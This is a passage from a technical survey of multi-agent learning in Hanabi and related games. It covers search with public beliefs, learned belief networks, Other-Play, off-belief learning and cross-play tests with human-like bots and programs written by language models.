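| Q-learning network | 23.45 (47%) | 24.30 (64%) | 24.49 (68%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56%) | 24.53 (71%) | 24.61 (76%) |

Letting one player search raises the hand-written SmartBot's score above that of SAD without search. Very experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that top human pairs might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of games if they aimed for it.

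### When the partner searches too

If both players search independently, each has the wrong model of the other. For example, the blueprint might be to hint exactly when your card is playable. Your partner sees that it is playable but finds through search that playing one of their own cards first would score more. You see no hint, so your filter removes every hand in which your card is playable, including your real one. Lerer and colleagues found that independent search by both players performed poorly.

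Joint search restores the correct likelihoods by having each player reproduce the other's search, using the same random seed. Your partner's search started from a view that included your cards, which you can't see, so you run it once for every hand you might hold and keep the hands that lead to the action you saw. Together, these runs give you the whole partial policy that your partner's search produced.

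Your partner has to do the same work, even though they can see which hand is real. Later searches by either player depend on what the partner would have done with the other hands, so both players need the same answer for every hand. In two-player Hanabi there can be nearly 10 million hands to check, which could make a single move take 10 million times as much computation as in one-player search.

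SPARTA limits computation by setting a maximum number of possible hands and delaying a player's search until the actual number falls below it. For example, you might search on the first turn and give a hint that reduces the possibilities for your partner's hand from nearly 10 million to 100,000. If that is still too many, your partner follows the blueprint. Once later hints and plays have narrowed the possibilities enough, both players reproduce your first search and correct the belief about your partner's hand, and your partner can then search too. Both players can tell from public information when this happens, so they always agree on who may search, and at least one of them always can.

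Raising the limit lets the players search on more turns, at a steep cost. These are results with SmartBot as the blueprint:

| Maximum number of hands | Turns with search | Simulations per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one player searches) | 50% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 180 million | 24.48 |

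The last row uses 1,200 times as many simulations as the first and scores 0.27 points higher. A game takes about two hours on one processor core with one-player search and 90 hours with the highest limit.

Training a network to imitate the searching player, then using it as a new blueprint, gives both players some of the benefit of search with less computation. Both players then have the same policy and know its likelihoods. Lerer and colleagues trained a network to imitate SmartBot with search. Without searching, the network scored 23.32, about a quarter of the way from SmartBot's 22.99 to the 24.21 of SmartBot with search. Adding one-player search raised the network's score to 24.37.

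SPARTA's joint search also looks only one move ahead. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) looks further by briefly retraining the policy network from the current position instead of calculating a separate value for each action in each situation. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the method's score of 24.62 as the best two-player result at that time.

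### Learning to predict the hand

Exact search has to list every possible hand, so its cost grows quickly with the amount of hidden information. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replace the list with a neural network that predicts the player's own cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_5 \mid \tau^i) = \prod_{k=1}^{5} P(c_k \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}, \tau^i)$$

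The network conditions each prediction on the earlier ones, so it can represent dependencies between cards that the Bayesian Action Decoder's separate beliefs miss. If two cards could each be the red 5 or the blue 5, and the network samples red for the first, it can give blue a probability close to 1 for the second.

The network is trained on games in which both players follow the blueprint. The true hand is known during training, and the network learns to give it a high probability. In the earlier example of a partner who hints with probability 0.9 or 0.2, the card is playable in 66% of the games that contain a hint, so the best prediction after a hint is 0.66. The network learns to approximate Bayes' rule from such games without being given the blueprint's action probabilities.

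Two other changes speed up the search. The simulations stop after a set number of turns, and the blueprint network estimates the rest of the score. The network's memory also records only public information, so the program doesn't have to replay the game from the start for every sampled hand. Hu and colleagues compared this with exact one-player search on blueprints trained for 1, 5 and 20 hours:

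| Method | Time per game | 1-hour blueprint | 5-hour blueprint | 20-hour blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | under 1 s | 15.38 | 22.99 | 24.08 |
| Exact search | 215 s | 19.53 | 24.16 | 24.52 |
| Learned belief, 16 turns ahead | 47 s | 19.27 | 24.04 | 24.48 |
| Learned belief, 1 turn ahead | 6 s | 17.99 | 23.69 | 24.26 |

The slower version of the learned search gets on average 91% of the gain from exact search and runs 4.6 times as fast. The faster version gets 55% and runs 35.8 times as fast, but its share of the gain falls from 63% with the weakest blueprint to 41% with the strongest.

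The advantage of learned search over exact search grows with hand size. With six cards each, exact search took 1,747 seconds per game, while learned search took 42 seconds and achieved 76% of exact search's score gain. With seven cards, exact search ran out of memory, but learned search raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

The learned belief is unreliable in positions that the training games rarely reached, and search can lead the player into such positions because it looks for moves the blueprint undervalued. With the strongest of the three blueprints, search scored 24.42 when it simulated to the end of the game, slightly less than the 24.48 it scored when it stopped after 16 turns. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer simulations lead the player into unfamiliar positions more often. With the longer simulations, the network failed to produce enough legal hands in 0.1% of games, about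 12 times as often as with the shorter ones, and the player had to fall back on the blueprint.

The network also assumes that the partner follows the blueprint. When both players used learned search independently, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. That is still above the blueprint's 24.08, so the wrong beliefs cancelled only part of the benefit.

### Updating the network during play

Joint search is hard to combine with a fixed belief network. The posterior depends on the partner's whole partial policy, and search produces a new partial policy each turn. The network would need to take that policy as an input, which no one had managed to do. In *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022) instead keep training the network during the game. After search sets the policy for a turn, the program samples from the current belief, simulates the turn under that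 policy, and trains the network on the results. The new policy affects the belief through the training examples, so the network doesn't need it as an input. The extra training also adapts the network to the current position.

Training the belief model further on every turn made approximate search over public beliefs possible for the first time in games with too many hidden possibilities to list. Sokota and colleagues demonstrated this on enlarged versions of Hanabi. The extra training adds computation to every turn, and errors can accumulate because each turn's belief is trained on samples from the previous one.

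### Beliefs for unfamiliar partners

A belief network trained on one policy learns only that policy's conventions. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained belief networks on games played by one, six or 12 different Hanabi policies, then tested them on policies left out of training. They used 13 SAD agents and 12 agents trained with other-play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. The SAD agents averaged 23.97 in self-play but 6.26 in cross-play, while the other-play agents averaged 23.1 in self-play and 16.88 in cross-play.

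Networks trained on several policies predicted the cards in a new policy's games almost as well as a network trained on that policy. The agents in each pool differed only in their random seeds, so this tests generalisation within a family. Predictions tended to be better when the new policy could cooperate well with at least one of the training policies.

Muglich and colleagues then used these beliefs to play with the unfamiliar partners. They started from a "best response" agent trained to play well with six policies from a pool. In one version, the agent searched over hands sampled from the belief, simulating partners drawn at random from those six policies. In another, the agent received the belief network's internal state as an input during training.

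| Agent | With new SAD partners | With new other-play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Best response alone | 10.29 | 17.49 |
| With search, belief trained on one policy | 11.32 | 17.81 |
| With search, belief trained on six policies | 12.01 | 18.31 |
| Best response that receives the six-policy belief | 12.36 | 18.30 |

For SAD partners, giving the belief to the agent clearly helped. Search also did better with six training policies than with one, but this difference is less certain (p ≈ 0.08 for SAD and 0.04 for other-play). Even the best SAD result is about half the self-play score, although the belief network could predict the partners' cards from their play fairly well. A likely reason is that the partner did not adapt. The agent could learn what the partner's hints meant, but the partner still interpreted the agent's hints by its own convention.

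With human partners, search may choose moves that no person would make. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) starts from a blueprint policy that imitates human Hanabi players and penalises SPARTA search for moving away from it. The resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation policy and scored much higher in self-play.

### Public beliefs in competitive games

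In poker, a player wants their actions to reveal as little as possible, so the right way to play one hand depends on how they would play the others. Kuhn's first player can profit from betting the king only because they sometimes bet the jack. Several poker programs therefore search for a policy covering every hand at once, starting from a public belief state, which combines the public belief with the public cards and bets. DeepStack (2017) trained networks to estimate the value of these states and re-solved the next part of the game at each decision. ReBeL (2020) learned the values and a policy by playing itself with search. Student of Games (2023) used one algorithm for poker, chess, Go and the board game Scotland Yard. In chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, the public belief state is the position on the board.

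An opponent can also exploit a player who trusts a fixed belief, even if the belief is correct in equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a coin game. Your opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, then you choose. You win 1 if both are heads, 2 if both are tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time. If you search with the belief that your opponent chose heads with probability 2/3, heads and tails both seem to be worth 2/3 on average, so always choosing tails looks as good as any other policy. An opponent who notices this can always choose heads, and you will win nothing.

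The standard protection changes the game the program searches. For each private hand, the simulated opponent can either play on or stop and take the payoff they could have had against the program's original policy. An exact solution of this game is no easier to exploit than the original policy. When it builds this game, the program weights hidden states by chance and its own past policy, not the opponent's. This protects the program against an opponent who departs from the model, but it rules out the inference that Hanabi search relies on.

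### Large hidden states and implicit beliefs

Programs that calculate with public belief states need a manageable number of private hands. Texas hold'em has 1,326, but Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the types of 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human Stratego player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. A belief network samples the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program simulates each candidate move up to 40 moves ahead. It then shifts its policy towards the better moves, with a penalty for departing too far from the original policy, and samples its move from the updated policy.

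The Stratego tests measured how much the belief and the penalty contribute, using Elo ratings, where a higher number means a stronger player:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search, assuming the opponent acts at random | 2148 |
| Search with the learned belief | 2218 |
| Search with the learned belief, but no penalty for leaving the original policy | 1733 |

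More than half of the gain from search came from inferring the opponent's pieces from its choices, although the margins of error on the two search ratings overlap slightly. Without the penalty, search was much worse than no search, because it exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents did not have.

The same method works in Hanabi without either player reproducing the other's search. The two-player score rose from 24.45 with no search to 24.61 with one player searching and 24.65 with both. With five players, it rose from 23.49 to 24.41 when all five searched. This is plausibly because the limited changes keep each player close to the policy the others assume when forming their beliefs. Hu and colleagues had reached about the same two-player score, 24.66, in 2021 by running exact one-player search on a larger blueprint.

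Kubicek and colleagues run reinforcement learning from the current position during play, instead of making a single policy update. Each round of learning changes the policy, which changes the hidden states likely to come later, so they retrain the belief network too. In Battleship, their method won over 80% of games against opponents without search. In their large test games, it also outscored the one-step update that Ataraxos uses. The program has to discard what it learns after each game, because changes made for one position degrade play in others.

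Other planners never produce a belief that can be sampled. MuZero (2019), a program that learned to play Go, chess and video games, searches with its own learned model of the game. Hu and colleagues note that with a recurrent network, such a program in effect searches with an implicit belief. Training shapes the network's memory to predict rewards and good moves rather than hidden cards. This approach avoids the computation needed to list or generate hands, but the belief is harder to check, and there is no separate partner model to replace when the partner changes.

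Planners that do sample hidden states still need to choose them well. According to *MAPLE* (2026), which adapts AlphaZero's search to games with hidden information, sampling uniformly from all the states a player cannot rule out often gives states far from the true one, which misleads the search.

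## Limiting how much is read into a partner's actions

Search and learned beliefs help when the partner follows the policy the observer assumes, but agents from separate training runs usually do not. In the Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), three for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 when paired with agents from different runs.

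The runs had given the same actions different meanings. One agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard their first card, while an agent from another run took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Each agent's likelihoods were correct for the partner it had trained with but wrong for the other agent, so each became confident of something false. The damage is smaller when runs differ only in their random seeds, as in Muglich and colleagues' experiments, where SAD agents averaged 6.26.

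### Other-Play

One remedy is to stop agents from adopting conventions that a stranger could not guess. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together would settle on a 1-point lever, but strangers have no way to agree on which one. If both pick at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

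The nine levers are interchangeable, since relabelling them leaves the game unchanged. Such a relabelling φ is called a symmetry. Other-Play trains an agent to do well with a partner who follows the same policy under a random relabelling:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \,\big]$$

Here *J* is the expected score and Φ is the set of symmetries. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 relabellings, and the training program shuffles the colours separately for each player in every game. Your "red" may reach your partner as "blue", so you gain nothing from a rule that "red" means "play your newest card" and "blue" means "discard it", and the agents don't learn such rules.

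The change costs almost nothing in self-play and greatly improves cross-play:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Training agents to predict whether each of their own cards is playable, the auxiliary task, helps more on its own than Other-Play does. Hu and colleagues think it pushes agents to rely on literal information. In games with members of a board game club, the Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 points under partial scoring, and the self-play bot averaged 9.15. A third mistake ended 45% of the Other-Play bot's games and 85% of the self-play bot's. Different people played the same 20 decks with each bot, and the Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 decks and tied on two.

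Other-Play cannot remove a convention that treats all colours alike. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change that rule, and another training run could just as well have produced a rule for a different card. Other-Play also requires the designers to know the game's symmetries in advance.

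### Fixing the interpretation of past actions

Conventions in self-play can start by accident. If your partner happens to hint slightly more often at playable cards, you learn to play hinted cards a little more often, which makes it more worthwhile for your partner to hint at playable ones. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, breaks this loop by having each player interpret past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while expecting everyone to follow the policy being learned, $\pi_1$, from now on.

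The value of a position to a player with history $\tau^i$ is therefore an average over the beliefs that $\pi_0$ would justify:

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

The value of an action *a* is the immediate reward *R* plus the value of what follows, averaged over the same beliefs:

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i_t) = \sum_{\tau_t} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau_t \mid \tau^i_t) \Big[ R(s_t, a) + \sum_{\tau_{t+1}} \mathcal{T}(\tau_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau_{t+1}) \Big]$$

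$\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state. The new policy then uses the noisy-choice formula introduced earlier, with a temperature *T* in place of 1/β:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\big)$$

In the earlier example, your partner hints that your third card is red when only a red 2 is playable. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, you put the chance that the card is playable at 2 in 9, whatever your partner's reasons were, so you would normally keep the card. But your partner knows that you will make good use of literal information, so they may spend another token to tell you the card's rank. Players at this level still inform each other deliberately, using only what the rules guarantee.

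Hu and colleagues then repeat the procedure, using $\pi_1$ as the assumed past policy for level 2, and so on for higher levels. If level-1 players name the colour of a playable red card with probability 0.9 and of an unplayable one with probability 0.2, a level-2 player who hears "red" will put the chance that the card is playable at 56%. Similarly, the trained level-1 agents choose whether to name a card's colour or its rank first based on which would make the partner more likely to have a playable card, given public information. The level-2 agents learn to read that choice as a signal.

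Like the Rational Speech Acts framework, the off-belief learning hierarchy starts from the literal meaning and adds one step of inference at a time. A cognitive hierarchy also has levels, but its players expect their partners to keep acting at a lower level, whereas off-belief learners expect their partners to play as well as they do.

### What Hu and colleagues proved

For any temperature above zero, a given $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, an action's value depends only on its reward and on beliefs that $\pi_0$ has already fixed, so the value is uniquely determined. At each earlier move, the value also depends on later choices, which are already determined. Ties don't create ambiguity, because the formula gives equally good actions equal probabilities instead of picking one arbitrarily. Separate teams that compute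 $\pi_1$ exactly from the same $\pi_0$ and temperature will therefore get the same policy, and their cross-play score will equal their self-play score.

Each level also scores at least as well in self-play as the policy it started from, apart from a small loss due to the temperature:

$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max} T}{e}$$

Here $t_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns. The bound holds because a team that plays $\pi_0$ throughout can be switched to $\pi_1$ one turn at a time, beginning with the last. At each switch, everyone has played $\pi_0$ up to that turn, so the assumed belief is correct and, without the noise in the formula, the new choice is at least as good as the old one. The noise lowers the expected score by at most $T/e$ per turn. For a 60-turn game and a temperature of 0.01, the total loss is at most about 0.22 points.

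A single level need not be an equilibrium, because a level-1 player could often gain by reading more into hints than their literal content. But if repeating the procedure eventually returns the same policy, that policy is an equilibrium to within $t_{\max}T/e$, even after moves nobody expected. The assumed past policy is then the real one, so players' beliefs are correct and no player can gain more than $T/e$ by changing one move. A standard result in game theory extends this to any number of changed moves.

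The last theorem concerns the bottom of the hierarchy. If $\pi_0$ ignores private information, then as the temperature approaches zero $\pi_1$ becomes the best policy that relies on literal information alone. Every candidate hand gives the observed action the same probability, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and leave

$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid \tau^i) \propto P(\tau) \prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)$$

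which contains only the deal and what the player saw. A Hanabi player who picks at random among legal moves very nearly meets this condition, as the set of legal hints reveals only a little about the partner's hand.

### Training on substituted hands

A program can apply the formulas directly only in very small games. In larger games, the agents could play $\pi_0$ up to some turn and $\pi_1$ afterwards, and train only on the turn where they switch. But random players would hardly ever reach the positions that good Hanabi players face late in a game.

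Hu and colleagues instead let the agents play real games with the policy they are learning, and change only the lesson they draw from each move. They first train a belief network on games played by $\pi_0$, using the method from Learned Belief Search. Then, on each turn:

1. The acting player chooses an action from its history, and the real game continues as usual.
2. The program draws a hand for that player from the belief network and puts it into a copy of the game.
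3. It applies the same action to the copy. The partner sees the substituted hand and replies with the current $\pi_1$.
4. The rewards from those two moves, plus the estimated value of the copy at the player's next turn, become the training target for the action.

Hu and colleagues call the moves in the copies fictitious transitions. They matter because partners in the real games choose their hints for a reason, so late in training a red card that someone has pointed out may be playable more than half the time. In the copies it is playable in about 2 games in 9, so the agent learns the value of playing it at those odds and does not learn that the hint could mean more.

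Giving an ordinary agent the literal belief as an extra input would not have this effect, because the agents would still develop conventions and the input would lose its meaning.

### The cat-and-dog game

A small game shows how the training methods differ. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the pet, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or end the game and gain 0.5 points.

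If they agree on what the light means, they earn 10 every time. Nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", though, and a pair with opposite codes loses 10. What Alice should do depends on the Bob she expects:

| Alice's action | Bob acts at random | Bob ignores the light but uses what he sees | Bob shares Alice's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use the light | 0.17 | 0.5 | 10 |
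| Remove the barrier | −4.83 | 5 | 5 |

Self-play agents learn the light code. Across ten runs, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10.

Off-belief learners score 5 with every partner by removing the barrier. Bob interprets the light as if a random Alice had set it, so he still considers the two pets equally likely. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice expects this, and expects him to guess correctly once he can see the pet, so she removes the barrier.

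At level 1 of a cognitive hierarchy, Alice expects a random Bob and ends the game for 1 point. With exact reasoning, a level-2 Alice would remove the barrier and earn 5, because a level-1 Bob guesses correctly when it is gone. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained skipped that solution and learned incompatible light codes instead. Learning error is one possible cause. Guessing after a light is worth only half a point less to Bob than bailing out, which is small next to payoffs of plus or minus 10, so a slightly wrong estimate could lead him to guess and give Alice a code to exploit.

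A cognitive hierarchy also needs more levels as games get longer. In a turn-based game with no hidden information, the hierarchy may need as many levels as there are moves to reach the best policy, whereas off-belief learning finds that policy at level 1.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained agents at four levels, with five runs per level, for two-player Hanabi with strict scoring. They tested the agents in self-play, in cross-play and with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that mostly names ranks to get cards played. They gave Color Bot an extra reward early in training to steer it towards naming colours. Clone Bot learned to imitate people from 240,954 games on an online platform, and averages 21.01 with a copy of itself.

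| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
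| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 score of 20.92 is a good estimate of what a two-player team can score using literal information alone. In more than 60% of their plays, these agents know both the colour and the rank of the card. In another 28% they know only the rank, often because the card would be playable in any colour it could be. They hint so much that they run short of tokens, and late in the game they sometimes risk a spare life by playing a card they know nothing about.

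Most of the remaining gain in score comes with one step of inference. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 2.5 points both in self-play and with Clone Bot, while the next two levels together add only 0.7 in each case. Play also becomes steadily less literal as the level rises. Fukushima and Puphal report that cards fail less often than literal odds predict, by 1.6 percentage points when level-1 agents play them and by 21.7 when level-5 agents do.

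Other-Play clearly beats the higher levels only when paired with Rank Bot, where it scores 22.81, and Rank Bot is one of the Other-Play runs. With partners who favour colours or imitate people, Other-Play does worse than even the level-1 agents. In three-player games, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play.

The K-level agents use the level-k idea, which Hu and colleagues had tried in their Other-Play work, where it scored no higher than 2.5 in cross-play. The later version trains each level against all the policies that the level below goes through as it learns. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explains that this helps because a changing and partly random partner reveals less, so the learner has to rely more on literal information. Predictions of a player's cards had a cross entropy of 1.58 when the belief model learned from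 level 1's final policy and 1.70 when it learned from the whole series. Higher cross entropy means a less informative belief.

### Limits of off-belief learning

Off-belief learning is guaranteed to produce a single policy only in games where players take turns. When two players choose simultaneously and score 1 if their choices match, there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can avoid this by having one player move first and hiding that move until the other has chosen. The second player then assumes that the first acted according to $\pi_0$. Who goes first may change the resulting policy.

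Separate runs also become less compatible as the levels rise. In Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. The cat-and-dog game suggests why. A level-1 Alice hardly ever uses the light, so the level-2 Bob sees very few examples of its use. If a run happens to contain a few more cats than dogs when the light is on, he may learn that the light signals a cat, and the next level will build on that. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation to counter this.

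The method takes a lot of computing. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) built their own version and needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor for a single two-player run up to level 6 (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*). The method also requires a simulator that can continue a game from a substituted hand (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). Designers have such a simulator for a card game, but may not for a task in the physical world.

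An off-belief learner does not adjust to its partner during play. If the partner has an unusual habit, the learner keeps interpreting the partner's actions as it did in training, however clear the evidence of the habit becomes. People, by contrast, often adapt to each other during a game and invent conventions as they go.

### Random play as a substitute for a belief model

By 2026, a much simpler method had outperformed off-belief learning in Hanabi cross-play. Policy-gradient training commonly includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in an agent's choices to encourage exploration. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus several times larger than usual and changed little else. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action.

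In one game, two players each pick one of three actions. They earn 2 if both pick the first or both pick the second, lose 2 if one picks the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either picks the third. With a small bonus, each training run settles on the first or second action by chance, so agents from different runs pick different actions half the time. When the bonus is large enough, neither the first nor the second action gains an advantage over the other, and agents in all runs favour the third. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, this change happened at a bonus weight between 1.0 and 1.2.

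Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for the weight on entropy. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable actions alike. Entropy has a single maximum, at completely random play, so a large enough weight on it leaves only one policy that training can reach. The proof covers agents that store separate action probabilities for every situation and follow the exact gradient. Forkel and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that it also covers noisy training steps after finding an error, though they still expect the claim to be true.

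The bonus also makes actions less informative, so players can't learn to rely on subtle signals. SAD's extra input removes this effect, but the effect helps in cross-play.

The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for agents with the same network and different bonus weights:

| Players | Weight 0.01: self-play | Weight 0.01: cross-play | Larger weight: self-play | Larger weight: cross-play |
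|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The larger weight is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. A different network raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. Forkel and colleagues' off-belief agents reached 24.30 at level 6 in two-player games.

The result is sensitive to other settings, including one that controls how much an agent relies on its own estimate of a position's value rather than on the rewards it later receives. When Forkel and colleagues lowered this setting from 0.9 to 0.8 with the weight at 0.05, two-player cross-play scores fell from 24.48 to 16.18, although self-play scores hardly changed.

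The method can also fail outright. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Bob gets 1 for bailing out, and removing the barrier carries a penalty of 3. High-entropy agents learn to remove the barrier and earn 7, the best result possible without a code. If the penalty is 8, removing the barrier still earns 2 when Bob guesses correctly, compared with 1 for ending the game. But for removal to be worthwhile, Bob must guess correctly at least eight times in nine, even if he bails out the rest of the time and never guesses wrong. The bonus needed to prevent light codes makes Bob too erratic for this, so Alice learns to end the game. Off-belief learning with a low temperature would avoid this problem, because Alice expects Bob to play well once he sees the pet.

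*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports similar problems in two other games. In a card-matching game, the gap between self-play and cross-play performance persisted at every bonus weight tried. In the cooking game OvercookedV2, cross-play matched self-play only after the bonus had made self-play much worse.

### Partners who play like people

Agents with high cross-play scores do not score as well with human-like partners. Chirra and colleagues tested published agents with two kinds of bot. The first kind learned from more than 147,000 games played by people and averages 23.80 in self-play. The second, Will-Hanabi, follows the written conventions of a community of experienced players and averages 21.05.

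| Two-player agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Policy gradient, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief, level 4 (original) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief, level 6 (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

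High entropy raised cross-play scores by almost nine points but did not measurably improve play with the bots trained on human games. The original off-belief agents have the lowest cross-play score of the three compatible methods but do best with those bots by a wide margin. These results weaken the earlier case for using cross-play as a stand-in for play with people. Agents that cannot work with copies of themselves may well fail with humans, but success with copies may only mean that the agents share conventions no human would use. Off-belief learning starts from literal meaning, which may lead to conventions closer to human ones, though the lower score of the level-6 version shows that this is not guaranteed. The two off-belief versions differ in their learning algorithm as well as their level, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

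No agent in the table does well with Will-Hanabi, whose conventions have to be taught. Chirra and colleagues had language models write Hanabi-playing programs, which the models could test only in self-play. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi, and 20.25 when the model also received a written description of the conventions. In self-play, the same programs scored only 20.55 and 21.81, respectively. Chirra and colleagues then trained high-entropy agents with a penalty for departing from a program's moves. With programs written by GPT-6 Astra, these agents scored 24.14 in cross-play, 21.75 with the bots trained on human games, and 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, more than Will-Hanabi scores with itself.

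### Yōkai and the value of cross-play tests

Cross-play in Hanabi is now so close to perfect that it can no longer separate good methods from better ones. For this reason Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, propose another cooperative game, in which players take turns looking at face-down cards and moving them to group the colours together. Chirra and colleagues list these scores for the version with nine cards and perfect memory:

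| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary entropy | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Policy gradient, high entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

The ranking of the trained agents differs from Hanabi's. Off-belief learning is weak even in self-play, and Other-Play has the highest average cross-play score of these agents. Forkel and colleagues found that in Yōkai, entropy closes the gap between self-play and cross-play only when the agents are too random to learn anything useful. The programs written by the two language models are far more compatible. This may be partly because models trained on much the same text interpret actions in similar ways, an advantage that agents trained from scratch lack. Chirra and colleagues don't think memory of the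 benchmarks explains the results. In OvercookedV2, for instance, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the standard kitchen layouts, but its programs still beat every trained agent there in cross-play. Some programs also detect when a partner departs from a convention and switch to a new one, which off-belief learners cannot do.

Another weakness of cross-play as a test is that it usually pairs agents that one team trained with the same code. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, argue that such agents may share hidden knowledge about each other. They favour training with a varied population of partners, and reduce the computation a large population needs by giving a single network many small output modules, each acting as a different partner. In a simple matrix game, their agent's cross-play improved markedly as the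 population grew.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much shared code matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. They trained Other-Play agents for Yōkai with 22 variants of the program, changing details such as the type of network memory and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 variants that scored at least 5 in self-play. In cross-play, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, well within the margin of error. This is reassuring for Other-Play, although one team wrote all the variants and the test covers only one game. They did not test off-belief learning, where separate teams could also build different belief networks, whose errors accumulate from level to level.

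## How much people, trained agents and language models infer from actions

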